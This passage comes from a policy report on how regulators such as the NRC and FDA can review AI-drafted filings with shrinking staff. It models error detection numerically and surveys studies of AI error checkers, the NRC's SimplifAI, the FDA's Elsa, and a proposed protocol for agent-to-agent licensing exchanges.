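Most of the people who left retired voluntarily, so the agency probably lost a lot of experience. Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reports that Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 people in 16 months, "including many senior executives and subject matter experts", and had added 59. GAO's total covers many kinds of jobs, though, so it doesn't show how many of the people who left had reviewed applications.

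The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave the NRC new powers to hire people directly, set pay more flexibly and award bonuses. By July 2026 the agency had paid $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 employees and had not used the other two powers. Officials told GAO that they had needed to finish a reorganisation first and still needed a planning tool to show which staff the agency lacks. They have postponed the tool several times and now plan to finish it by the end of December 2026. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the NRC's chairman, repeats earlier advice to evaluate the incentives for hard-to-fill jobs. The NRC had not carried out any of GAO's priority recommendations in the previous year.

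The 18-month deadline for new reactors comes from Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The order also gives the NRC 12 months to decide on a licence renewal. The NRC has been finishing reviews ahead of its own schedules. Its *Licensing Efficiencies* lists six safety reviews that took a total of 99 months instead of the planned 122. The review of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor took 18 months instead of 27. The NRC also met the 18-month limit for Long Mott, accepting the application in May 2025 and issuing the permit in November 2026.

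The NRC is cutting staff hours as well as shortening deadlines. It completed the six reviews with 6 to 43 percent fewer resources than it had estimated, and it is taking at least 15 percent off its estimates for new reviews. A shorter deadline alone need not mean less checking, because more people can work on an application at once. The NRC's estimate for Long Mott, for example, is 28,500 staff hours, which equals about eleven people working full time for 18 months.

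Some of these savings probably weaken checking very little. The agency reused environmental information from its review of Kairos Power's first Hermes reactor when it reviewed the second. Other savings remove a layer of scrutiny. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel of outside experts, now concentrates on "novel and noteworthy issues", so it is less likely to read a routine section that contains a wrong number.

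The NRC is also rewriting much of its rulebook. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers counted 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under revision and asked how many staff hours the work had taken. The NRC's inspector general listed reforming regulation "while ensuring regulatory integrity" first among the agency's challenges for fiscal 2026.

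At the May hearing, senators questioned the NRC's plan to speed up reactor reviews with data from the Departments of Energy and Defense, according to FedScoop (2026). Reusing another department's data saves time if someone there checked it properly. If nobody did, the NRC could receive errors that its reviewers would have less reason to question because the data came from an official source.

### Deadlines at the FDA and the SEC

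In March 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services announced a plan to cut about 3,500 of the roughly 20,000 jobs at its Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The department said the cuts would spare drug reviewers and inspectors, but reviewers depend on project managers and other support staff. The announcement also didn't cover people who chose to leave. Across the government, nearly 378,000 employees left in 2025 and about 127,000 joined, according to a GAO summary in beSpacific's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). Most agencies shrank by more than 10 percent.

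The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs, after an initial 60-day check. In June 2025 it announced vouchers that offer selected companies a decision in one to two months.

For most companies, the tightest limit is the thirty days the agency has to object to a first trial in people. The source reports behind one of Takeda's two applications ran to 18,870 pages. Reviewers would have to read 629 pages a day, including weekends, to finish them in that time. Several specialists share the work, but they still have to rely heavily on the summaries, which are the documents Takeda and Weave had AI redraft.

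The SEC has a legal minimum instead of a deadline. It must review each of more than 7,400 listed companies at least once every three years, which means about 2,500 reviews a year, or ten every working day. The minimum is based on the number of companies rather than the number of pages, so if reports got longer, the SEC could still comply by reading a smaller part of each.

### How many errors can an agency catch in a fixed number of hours?

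In a hypothetical example, filings grow but the agency's hours do not, so it can read only 10 percent of the text closely. A draft has 100 errors, and the firm's reviewers remove 80. The agency catches 90 percent of the errors in the part it reads closely. On average, that part contains 2 of the 20 remaining errors, so the agency catches 1.8 and misses 18.2.

Now suppose AI makes the document three times as long, with the same number of errors per page. The draft has 300 errors, and the firm removes 240 of them. With the same hours as before, the agency can closely read only 3.3 percent of the text. It still catches 1.8 errors, but now 58.2 remain. The general formula is:

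*errors remaining = errors in the draft × share the firm misses × (1 − share of text the agency reads closely × share of errors it catches there)*

The table shows how the result changes with the length of the text and the effort on each side.

| Case | Errors after the firm's check | Errors the agency catches | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 20 | 1.8 | 18.2 |
| The agency has a sixth fewer hours | 20 | 1.5 | 18.5 |
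| The firm removes 90 errors instead of 80 | 10 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Three times the text, same agency hours | 60 | 1.8 | 58.2 |
| Three times the text, same hours at both the firm and the agency | 220 | 6.6 | 213.4 |

Losing a sixth of its hours barely changes the agency's result, because it caught few errors even before the cut. The firm's check matters far more. If the firm removes 90 errors instead of 80, half as many remain. To match that on its own, the agency would have to read about 61 percent of the text closely, six times as much as before.

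The last row covers the case where the firm doesn't add reviewers when its drafts get longer, so it checks a third of the text and removes 80 of the 300 errors. The agency catches more errors than in any other case. Someone who judged the agency by the number of errors it found would think its reviews had improved, even though nearly twelve times as many errors got through.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the errors are spread evenly, that the agency picks its pages without regard to risk, and that it catches nothing in the pages it only skims. A 90 percent catch rate is also generous, since reviewers in one trial of peer review found about a third of the major errors. If the agency caught only a third of the errors in the pages it read closely, it would find 0.7 of the 20 errors in the original draft and miss 19.3.

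The assumption about errors per page is probably the weakest. Some of the extra length in AutoIND's drafts, for example, was harmless detail. If the longer draft had only the original 100 errors, spread over three times as many pages, the agency would catch 0.6 errors instead of 1.8, so even accurate padding would make errors harder to catch.

AI doesn't always make filings longer. In the Esade study, risk sections with more AI involvement were shorter than the others. Tripling the text shows how sensitive the result is to length, but it isn't a forecast.

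### Reading the riskiest parts first

Agencies concentrate on the parts of an application that matter most to the decision rather than choosing pages at random, and this changes the result considerably.

Suppose 5 of the 20 errors that survive the firm's check are material, and 4 of those 5 are in the tenth of the text that the agency reads closely. If the agency catches 90% of the errors in the text it reads closely, it catches 3.6 of the material errors on average and misses 1.4. An agency that chose the same number of pages at random would catch about 0.45. Choosing pages by risk catches eight times as many material errors in the same number of hours.

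If the document then triples in length, the number of errors reviewers miss depends on where the new text goes. If AI adds only background text with no material errors, reviewers can skim it and still read all the critical pages, so they catch 3.6 of the 5 errors, as before. But if the critical pages triple too, there are 15 material errors, 12 of them in the critical pages. Reviewers have time to read only a third of those pages, so they still catch 3.6 errors and miss 11.4.

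Staff losses also matter more to an agency that reads selectively. With a sixth fewer hours for the critical pages, it would miss 2 of the 5 material errors, up from 1.4. Choosing the right pages also takes experience, and the NRC has been losing experienced staff to retirement.

The method is poor at catching serious errors in sections that seem routine. For example, a reviewer looking for signs of toxicity might treat the preparation of the drug mixture as routine and overlook the missing check on it in AutoIND's drafts. If firms learned which sections got little attention, they might also check those sections less carefully.

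### The NRC's AI tools

AI could help with this shortage of reading time, since software can process a whole application in minutes. The NRC's main tool is SimplifAI, an internal chatbot the agency launched in August 2025. It uses an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). The agency also gave it standing instructions, including the NRC's mission and its principles of good regulation, so staff don't have to include them in every prompt.

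The agency makes versions called companions for particular jobs. Each companion combines rules for the model, a curated collection of documents and a list of prepared prompts. Nakanishi, an NRC branch chief who works on power uprates, describes the companions in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*. In a power uprate, the owner of an existing plant asks to run it at higher power. A review can cover about 120 technical areas and involve 17 branches, and the agency wants to finish in under 12 months.

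One companion helps project managers with the acceptance review by looking for the required elements and summarising the application in plain language. This should save staff some tedious work, but AI-written drafts will usually have something under every required heading, so they should easily pass a completeness check.

The project managers' companion can also suggest how much review each section needs. In Nakanishi's example, the prompt tells the model to sort the numbered sections of an application into three bins, using the NRC's guidance on graded reviews, and to explain each choice. This is reading by risk with AI help, so a sorting mistake could cause the agency to miss material errors. In the example with 5 material errors, if the model wrongly marked a section containing two of them as routine, the agency would catch 1.8 of the 5 instead of 3.6, however carefully its specialists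 read the rest. An experienced reviewer can use the written explanations in the table to find a section that is in the wrong bin and move it.

A second companion is for technical reviewers. Its uses include comparing an application with precedents, checking it against questions the agency asked about earlier applications, and extracting information about the plant's existing licence. The old questions are probably the most useful for finding errors, because they record what experienced reviewers doubted. They are less useful for catching invented sources, because reviewers seldom had to ask about those when people wrote the drafts.

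Precedents also go out of date. With so many regulations and guidance documents under revision, curators will have to keep removing old documents, or the companion may compare an application with a standard that no longer applies. Nakanishi says the agency "will not shortcut" curation.

The NRC has also piloted a generative AI tool on an application for a new uranium enrichment plant, and its staff have used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to look up precedents and compare documents. *NRC's AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025), by two of the agency's technology officials, describes plans to extend AI to acceptance reviews, licensing and inspections during 2026 and to test AI agents.

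How much the NRC uses AI is unclear. Its public inventory, *How We Are Using AI*, has four entries, two of them for tools already in use. Basia Sall, the chief data officer, told FedScoop in March 2026 that the agency had many more uses but had grouped them together, and that most were still pilots. She also said the agency was testing models from OpenAI and Google entirely on public data. That is a sensible precaution, but the tests can't show how well the models handle proprietary calculations.

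According to the inventory, one purpose of SimplifAI is to preserve institutional knowledge as staff leave. The tool may help a new reviewer find an old decision quickly. But Nicholas Buggs, the agency's chief enterprise architect for technology, told FedScoop that the efficiency would come from users who bring their own institutional knowledge to the tool. A reviewer with thirty years' experience can tell when an answer leaves out an important precedent, but her replacement may not know the precedent exists and so would not notice the omission.

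### Elsa and HALO at the FDA

The FDA launched an AI assistant, Elsa, in June 2025. The agency said staff were already using it to summarise side effects, compare product labels and speed up reviews of trial plans. The following month, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. They also said it was of little use for reviews because it couldn't open many of the documents they needed, including companies' submissions. Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's head of AI, acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate, as other language models can.

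CNN spoke to only a few employees, so its report doesn't show how often this happened. The FDA has also upgraded Elsa several times since. But the episode shows that the agency's tools can add errors to a review as well as find them.

Companies will correct some of these errors. If Elsa's summary cites a nonexistent study that makes a drug look dangerous, and a reviewer asks the company about it, the company will quickly reply that the study doesn't exist. If the summary omits a real safety finding, the company has no reason to point this out and may never learn of it. The errors that remain will therefore tend to favour approval.

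On 6 May 2026 the FDA announced Elsa 4.0, which is available to all its staff, and a data platform called HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data). HALO brings together more than 40 separate sources of applications and other submissions from across the agency. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* that the FDA is connecting the two so that staff can ask Elsa about this data without uploading documents for each chat.

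This partly solves the access problem that employees described in 2025. It could also make it much easier to check documents against each other. A reviewer could ask Elsa to compare the dose in a summary with the dose in the study report behind it, or a company's answer with what the company wrote two years earlier. Access to the right documents doesn't guarantee a correct comparison, though. The Idaho drafting tool got the leak rate wrong even though it had the design document.

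The law firm Hogan Lovells lists other features that the FDA added to Elsa in 2026. Elsa can now turn scanned pages and images into searchable text, which should help with old submissions. It can also analyse data and draw charts, so a reviewer might use it to recalculate a company's results, which would be a more valuable check than rereading the company's text. Elsa can also search the web and generate documents. If reviewers use it to draft their own assessments, the agency will need to check those drafts for the same errors it looks for in companies' filings.

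The FDA says that Elsa doesn't train on companies' data and that FDA experts verify what goes into the tool, how it does the analysis and how staff use the results. Chew and Hauke (2026), in *FDA's HALO Platform And Elsa 4.0*, write that these assurances matter but still see five critical risks for companies. How well verification protects against errors depends on how staff do it. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw only an AI explanation accepted most of the wrong answers. A reviewer who checks an Elsa summary by asking Elsa to explain it would be in much the same position.

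### Time savings and error rates

Both agencies have claimed that AI speeds up review work. In May 2025, just before Elsa's launch, the FDA quoted one of its drug scientists as saying that AI let him do review tasks in minutes that used to take three days. In June 2026, Sall said that AI was shortening the NRC's reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

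The NRC was finishing reviews early before it had AI tools, though the tools may well have saved it some time. Its reviews of the two Kairos reactors ended in 2023 and 2024. SimplifAI was available for at most the last four or five months of the TerraPower safety review, which staff finished by mid-December 2025. The NRC has also introduced the executive order's deadlines, new ways of reusing earlier work and a narrower role for its advisory committee. To separate the effect of AI from these changes, the agency would have to compare similar applications that staff reviewed with and without AI.

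A review can also get faster without becoming more accurate. As part of the power uprate project, Nakanishi's team is asking which requests for additional information are still necessary. Some of the old questions probably weren't, and dropping them would speed up reviews without reducing safety. But dropping questions that used to expose errors would also speed up reviews, so nobody could tell from the time saved alone which kind staff had dropped.

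None of the three agencies appears to have published an error rate for the AI tools its reviewers use. The NRC's inventory describes expected benefits, Nakanishi's slides give lessons learned but no accuracy figures, and the FDA's announcement covers features and data. In *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, Flanders promised that the NRC would set performance measures in seven areas, including productivity, adoption and public confidence. Accuracy is not one of them, although it could come under governance. Idaho National Laboratory's slides for the NRC workshop on permitting called for "a strict methodology" for verifying AI results in regulation.

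The missing figures could change the earlier calculation a lot. If a tool read the whole original draft and found 30 percent of the errors that survive the firm's check, it would find 6 of the 20, more than three times as many as specialists who read a tenth of the text closely. If the text tripled, it would find 18 of 60. So even a mediocre tool could be worth having. But if four out of five of its warnings were false, staff would have to look into 30 warnings to confirm those 6 errors, or 90 for the longer text, which would leave them less time for close reading. An agency can't tell whether the tool helps without knowing both what share of errors it finds and what share of its warnings are false.

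The NRC could measure them fairly cheaply with its own records, which include old applications, the questions its staff asked about them and the revisions that firms made in reply. It could give a companion an original application without the later correspondence, then count how many problems it flags out of those that led to revisions. Reviewers would also have to examine the companion's other warnings, since some might be real errors that the staff missed. To cover errors that nobody has found, the agency could plant errors in the old applications, including omissions and plausible wrong values, and test its reviewers on the same documents with and without the companion.

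## How many errors do AI checkers find?

An agency that tests an AI checker on old applications needs to know the checker's recall, the share of real errors it finds, and its precision, the share of its warnings that point to real errors.

A checker that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall, and one that flagged only a single glaring mistake would have perfect precision. Researchers therefore often combine the two in an F1 score, which is high only when both are high:

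*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

Accuracy, the share of all items that a checker judges correctly, can be very misleading. If 1 percent of the statements in a filing are wrong, a program that never gives a warning is 99 percent accurate. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if passages from financial reports met particular accounting requirements. GPT-4's accuracy averaged about 72 percent on the international standards. But the right answer was "no" in 82 of the 100 cases, so a program that always answered "no" would have been 82 percent accurate. The models tested are long out of date, but the same problem affects any checker whose maker reports only its accuracy.

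### The Princeton test

*Who Checks the Citations?*, by Liu and colleagues at Princeton, is the most detailed test of AI checkers and uses legal citations. The researchers put together 1,300 short texts. A thousand were excerpts from federal appeal briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were language models' statements of what a case had decided, and 258 of these were wrong. The texts contain 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them faulty.

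The researchers gave GPT-5 access to web search and CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, and let it take up to 30 steps per text. The table shows its recall for each of the five types of error.

| Error | How the researchers planted it | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | They made up a reference | 100% |
| The name and reference belong to different cases | They swapped in another case's name or reference | 100% |
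| The quotation is wrong | They replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% |
| The case does not support the claim | They changed the claim (the model-written statements also count here) | 83.2% |
| The page reference is wrong | They gave a different page of the same decision | 52.8% |

Across the 390 texts that the researchers kept for testing, GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4 percent and an F1 score of 55.0 percent. Rearranging the F1 formula gives the precision:

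*precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41*

The paper's results table has the same figure, 40.8 percent. About six in ten of GPT-5's warnings were therefore false.

Some of the mistakes came from missing information rather than poor reasoning. Many decisions have page numbers only in commercial databases, which GPT-5 could not use, so it often could not check page references. The test also included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25 percent of them. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 percent, apparently because it treated a missing record as proof that the case was invented. An agency's tool could make the same mistake with a firm's internal test reports, which are not in any public database.

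Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, running the model Opus 4.8. It had lower recall than GPT-5 (62.8 percent) but much higher precision (76.1 percent). For every 100 planted errors, GPT-5 would find about 84 and give roughly 120 false warnings, while Claude Code would find about 63 and give about 20. A reviewer using GPT-5 would have to check about 100 more false warnings to catch about 21 more errors. The extra checking could be worthwhile for a reactor's safety limits but probably not for the page numbers in a brief.

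Both models are out of date, and newer ones may do better. But whole documents are harder to check than excerpts. Half the texts had no more than two citations, and GPT-5 still ran out of steps on 29.5 percent of them. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

### What if errors are rare?

About a quarter of the citations in the Princeton test were faulty, far more than in most real documents. In the same researchers' drafting experiment, for example, GPT-5.1 got only 6.57 percent of citations wrong. A filing that people had already checked should have even fewer errors.

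A checker's precision falls when errors are rarer, even if the checker works as well as before, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct statements to flag by mistake. The Princeton scores can't show how large this effect would be, because the researchers counted pieces of flagged text rather than citations. A piece could be a case name, a quotation or a whole sentence, so the share of sound citations that GPT-5 wrongly flagged is unknown.

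The next table therefore uses a hypothetical checker that finds 84 percent of faulty citations. One version wrongly flags 10 percent of sound citations, and the other wrongly flags 1 percent.

| Share of citations that are faulty | Precision if it flags 10% of sound citations | Precision if it flags 1% of sound citations |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 74% | 97% |
| 6.57% | 37% | 86% |
| 1% | 8% | 46% |

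A set of 10,000 citations, 100 of them faulty, illustrates the bottom row. The checker finds 84 of the faulty citations. At the higher false-alarm rate, it also flags 990 of the 9,900 sound ones, so 84 of its 1,074 warnings are correct. A vendor could truthfully advertise 74 percent precision from a test in which a quarter of the citations were faulty, and an agency that bought the tool could still find that 92 percent of the tool's warnings were false.

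Even so, a checker with 8 percent precision may be worth using. If a reviewer needs five minutes to look up a citation, checking the 1,074 warnings would take her about 90 hours, while checking all 10,000 citations would take more than 800. If she checked only the warnings, she would miss 16 errors but save nearly nine-tenths of the time.

If an engineer instead had to spend a day redoing a calculation to check each warning, 1,074 warnings would keep one engineer busy for more than four years. The lowest precision an agency can accept therefore depends on how long it takes to dismiss a false warning.

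### Checking forms against documents

The closest test to an agency's daily work comes from Portugal, where the government used AI to check claims for public money. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte et al., 2025) describes a programme that repaid people for energy-saving home improvements. The programme received about 80,000 applications, with an average of eleven supporting documents each.

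GPT-4o extracted details such as the buyer's name and the invoice total from the documents. The system compared them with what the applicant had entered on the form. If they matched, it marked the item for the reviewer as needing no verification. If they differed, it flagged the item for her to check by hand.

The researchers examined about 7,000 of these checks in 200 applications. The system was right in 88 percent of them, and reviewers could skip the manual check in about 76 percent. Reviewers' productivity rose by 20.1 percent after the system came in, and the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8 to 20.4 percent. Reviewers' growing experience may explain some of these changes, since the figures compare two periods rather than two groups working at the same time.

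Marques and colleagues report that the system rarely missed a real error, though they call these misses "false positives" when the usual term is "false negatives". But a few misses among 7,000 checks could be a large share of the real errors if few of the fields contained one. The 88 percent figure, like any accuracy score, can also be high when a system misses many of the real errors, so neither result gives the system's recall.

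The method should work for any filing in which each entry has a source document, such as a summary of a drug's animal studies. But the Portuguese system could not process about 10 percent of the documents because of their formats, and blurry scans made its results worse.

### Checking numbers and tables

Software does best when there is a fixed rule for whether something is wrong. Lu, Zheng and Han (2026) describe PROVE, a system for checking the tables in clinical trial reports, in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*. Two of them work at the drugmaker Daiichi Sankyo and the third at Bristol Myers Squibb.

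PROVE uses a language model only to work out what each row and column of a table means, and ordinary code then checks the numbers. For instance, if a table gives 12 of 48 patients as 30 percent, the code recalculates the percentage and gets 25. The code also checks that a confidence interval's bounds are in the right order and that two tables use the same number of patients.

The researchers generated ten synthetic cancer trials and planted 15 discrepancies in each. When the tables used the labels the rules expected, the code found every discrepancy without a language model. When they reworded the labels, the best version without a language model found only 59 percent. With ChatGPT 5.2 interpreting the labels, PROVE found 99.3 percent and gave no false warnings.

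Seven biostatisticians each checked one of the same sets of tables, for between 15 minutes and an hour. On average they found 46.7 percent of the discrepancies, and 52.6 percent of their warnings were right. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because they had little time and the scoring counted a warning as false if it pointed to a number next to the altered one. PROVE also had a large advantage, because the researchers planted only the kinds of discrepancy that its rules cover. Its recall would be much lower on errors that no rule covers.

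Annual reports need a different check, because the same figure often appears in several tables. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (Pang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds these repeated figures in Chinese prospectuses, auditors' reports and annual reports. Comparing two numbers is trivial, but finding the pairs that should be the same is hard, since the average auditor's report in the study contained 8,825 numbers, with only one true pair for every 73,362 false ones.

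The best versions of the system matched pairs with F1 scores of 87 to 92 percent, which is impressive given how rare true pairs are. One of them needed about 41 seconds per document. But at 87 percent precision, the system would wrongly match about 150 pairs in an average auditor's report. Each wrong match would produce a false warning if the two numbers differed, and a carefully prepared report might have only a handful of real inconsistencies.

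Pang and colleagues report that an earlier, less accurate tool for the same task still cut auditors' working hours by 52 to 68 percent. Auditors can dismiss a false warning quickly because they can see both numbers.

### Asking a model to review a whole document

Checkers do much worse when they are told only to review a document. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to an AI conference. Each error contradicted something else in its manuscript, so a careful reader could find it without outside knowledge. Two models wrote peer reviews of the manuscripts and found 12.1 percent of the errors.

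Explicitly telling the models to verify the contents raised the detection rate to 22.2 percent. With the ordinary prompt, neither model detected any reversed trends, such as a sentence saying that accuracy fell when the tables showed that it rose. The models found fewer errors and gave higher scores when they received the figures as well as the text. When they received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not been given.

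Alharbi used two older models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, so these rates are lower than the best models of late 2026 would achieve. GPT-5 did considerably better in *To Err Is Human*, the study of mistakes in published AI papers. One copy of the model looked only for objective mistakes, and another reviewed each warning and removed those it judged false. The checker found 60 percent of 90 planted errors, and 83.2 percent of the mistakes it reported in published papers were real.

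The precision figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers measured it on papers in which the checker had already reported a serious mistake. Recall was highest for formulas (66.7 percent) and lower for errors in ordinary text (55.9 percent), though with so few planted errors the gap could be due to chance. This checker was much better but still missed two in five errors, and the papers were far shorter than a reactor application.

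The two studies used different models, papers and errors, so their results don't show how much of the gap comes from the instructions. But Alharbi's second prompt nearly doubled recall with the same models and manuscripts. An agency would probably find more errors with a tool that runs specific checks than with one that writes a general review.

### Finding what is missing

AI checkers are particularly weak at finding omissions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and an edited copy, and asked what the editor had removed. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, models that spotted added text with F1 scores of at least 86 percent scored 56.9 percent lower on average when the text was missing. They did worse when there were fewer omissions, so a single missing safety result may be especially hard to find.

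One explanation is that language models work by giving weight to the words in their input, and a gap has no words to weight. The models did substantially better when the researchers put a marker wherever they had removed something, which supports this explanation.

A checker can find some omissions it would otherwise miss by first listing the facts in the source and then looking for each one in the document. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a check of this kind found omissions that AI judges had missed when they assessed a clinical note as a whole. An agency could do the same with a drug summary, but only if it has the full study reports. Someone would also have to decide which of the thousands of facts in those reports belong in the summary, or the checker would report most of them as missing.

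Models have similar trouble noticing when the right answer is missing. In Demir's October 2026 test, ordinary language models chose a legal ruling in 38 to 86 percent of the questions where none was right. A reviewer who asks a model for the passage that supports a firm's claim may therefore get only the closest match when no passage supports it.

Asking a second model reduces errors. Demir paired Gemini 3.8 Flash with a "decision model", which gives a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Gemini alone chose a wrong ruling in 18.4 percent of all questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if the decision model agreed, the rate fell to 9.4 percent. This also made more work for people, because the share of questions that went to a person even though the right ruling was on the list rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent.

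### Which errors can software check?

Software can check fairly reliably whether a source exists, whether the arithmetic is right, and whether tables agree with each other. Finding other errors requires the source data or an expert, as the table shows.

| Question | What the checker needs | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited source exist? | A complete database of such sources | Very well, but gaps in the database cause false warnings |
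| Is the arithmetic right? | The filing and a rule for each calculation | Very well for errors that the rules cover |
| Do the tables agree? | The filing and a way to match related numbers | Well, though wrong matches cause false warnings |
| Does the source support the claim? | The full text of the source | Fairly well for legal cases |
| Is anything important missing? | The source data and a list of what matters | Poorly, unless the checker goes through the facts one by one |
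| Do the main findings get enough prominence? | An expert who knows what the decision depends on | None of these studies tested it |

The first row is less useful for regulators than for courts, because an agency would need the firm's register of documents to check most of the sources. Consistency checks would also miss a leak rate that a model invented and the firm copied into every table, because the tables would agree.

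Fixed rules could catch some errors that seem to require judgement. Suppose a draft gives a reactor's safety limit of 850 °C as the top of its operating range. A simple rule that the operating range must stay a certain distance below the safety limit would catch this, but someone has to think of the rule before the error occurs.

Emphasis is harder to check with rules. A program can count how many lines a toxicology summary gives to liver damage, but the right number depends on how serious the damage was and who will take the drug. A current language model might assess this well, but the agency would still need an expert to judge whether to trust that assessment.

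### Should agencies give reviewers these tools?

The best argument for using AI checkers is that reviewers can't read everything closely and software can process all of it. The Portuguese system processed about 80,000 applications in less than three weeks, at an average cost of about nine euro cents each. Checkers also find errors that careful people miss. In the Princeton test, GPT-5 found more than ten genuine errors, mostly misspelled names and wrong numbers, in briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts years before.

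Opponents can point out that false warnings use up reviewers' time and patience. Some of the Portuguese reviewers lost confidence in the system after it made mistakes, although most were minor errors or false alerts. Marques and colleagues warn that people who lose trust in a tool may stop using it. An agency would then have paid for a checker its reviewers don't use, and they would miss its correct warnings too.

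Trusting the software too much is probably the greater danger, because a reviewer may stop reading the parts it did not flag. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds half the errors, and a weak checker finds 22 percent. If she reads as carefully as before and also follows up the warnings, she will find about 61 percent, assuming she and the checker miss errors independently. If she only follows up the warnings, she will find 22 percent.

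A second Portuguese programme gives some reason to worry about this. Reviewers there had to summarise companies' funding applications, which ran to more than 50 pages. The summaries they wrote without AI shared little wording with GPT-4o's, scoring below 0.35 on standard measures that run from 0 to 1. When they worked from the AI summaries, the scores rose above 0.9. Marques and colleagues treat this as better agreement between the tool and the reviewers. It seems more likely that the reviewers kept most of the AI's text. The AI summaries may have been good, but the reviewers' agreement is no longer independent evidence of that.

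Most of these tests use errors that researchers planted, which may be easier or harder to find than the ones in real filings. None of the tests used a reactor or drug application under review. An agency should therefore treat the published scores as a reason to run its own trial, not as a forecast of how well a checker would do on the filings it reviews.

On balance, the case for narrow checks is strong. When a program recalculates percentages or compares tables, a reviewer can confirm its warnings in seconds and concentrate on omissions and emphasis. The case for a general AI reviewer is much weaker, because its recall is lower and a lack of warnings is easier to mistake for approval. Agencies could reduce that risk by having reviewers read the critical pages before they see any warnings, and by listing beside the results the kinds of error the software did not look for.

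## What happens when AI writes the filing and AI reviews it?

Firms can run AI checkers too. The Department of Energy plans to have a reviewing agent check AI-drafted nuclear documents before anyone submits them, and FDA reviewers can use Elsa to read applications that drug companies drafted with their own AI tools. For now, people relay questions and answers between firms and regulators. In June 2026, researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, with a colleague at Idaho National Laboratory, proposed having AI agents do much of this too.

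### The Regulatory Context Protocol

Dave and colleagues propose the Regulatory Context Protocol, a set of rules for messages between an applicant's AI agents and a regulator's. They argue that much of the time and money in a reactor review goes to formal exchanges, in which even a simple question can take 60 to 90 days to draft, approve, send and answer. If each side used AI only internally, both would write faster but would still have to wait for each other.

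Under the protocol, every message has a type from a fixed list, such as an information request, a document submission or a formal request for additional information. The sending agent signs the message and labels it as public, proprietary or security-related. A neutral host then adds it to a shared record that nobody can change without leaving a trace. This record is also the official docket, so the agents can't settle anything outside it. Each side keeps its data on its own systems, and the other side sees only what the messages contain.

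People still make the binding decisions. Someone has to sign before the applicant files a document or the regulator issues a formal request or a safety evaluation, and staff can watch the agents' exchanges and step in at any point. A signature proves who sent a statement but not that it is true, and the researchers warn that a hallucination becomes permanent once signed, so the agents must also link binding statements to a source.

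The shared record would be an improvement on the Long Mott audits, for which the NRC planned to publish only a summary. With the protocol, judges or investigators could later read each question and answer, even if the public could not see all of them.

The protocol is still a research project. *DOE NE Regulatory Framework Modernization* (Grabaskas, 2026) lists it alongside the drafting work with Everstar. Argonne National Laboratory's *Modernizing nuclear licensing to expedite advanced reactor deployment* describes it as a possible "digital express lane" between reactor vendors and regulators. NRC staff have been more cautious about their own tools and wrote that an AI companion "must always be an assistance tool". Dave and colleagues acknowledge that adopting the protocol would require new regulations and staff guidance.

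### One request for additional information

The researchers tried the protocol in a mock review of PRO-AID, software that detects faults in a sodium test loop at Argonne. They built the agents for both sides. One exchange went as follows:

1. The regulator's agent searched a library of NRC documents and noticed that the application claimed to meet a software standard but gave no evidence of testing.
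2. It sent an information request asking how the applicant had tested the software.
3. The applicant's agent replied that the developers had compared the software with data from real facilities, but were still revising the formal documents.
4. The regulator's agent asked for the test results. The applicant's agent answered that the formal reports were unfinished and that the preliminary results had not had an independent quality review.
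5. The regulator's agent drafted a formal request for the design documents, the test reports and an analysis of the uncertainties. An NRC reviewer would have to approve this draft before it went out.

The demonstration stops there because engineers would have to do the missing work before anyone could answer. The result is encouraging because the agent noticed an omission, which AI checkers often fail to do, though it had some help from NRC documents that set out what an application should contain.

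Another exchange in the same mock review ended without a formal request. The regulator's agent asked for the settings of the software's fault alarm. The applicant's agent gave a false alarm probability of 1 percent and predicted fewer than one false alarm a day. After a follow-up question, it quoted results from 10,000 simulated runs and said a validation report was available. The regulator's agent closed the question without opening the report. Both rounds together took less than two minutes.

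The two false alarm figures are hard to reconcile. The software looks at 100 seconds of data at a time, and a day contains 864 such periods. If each period had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, there would be eight or nine a day. There may be a good explanation, such as the software alerting operators only after several alarms in a row, but the regulator's agent did not ask for one.

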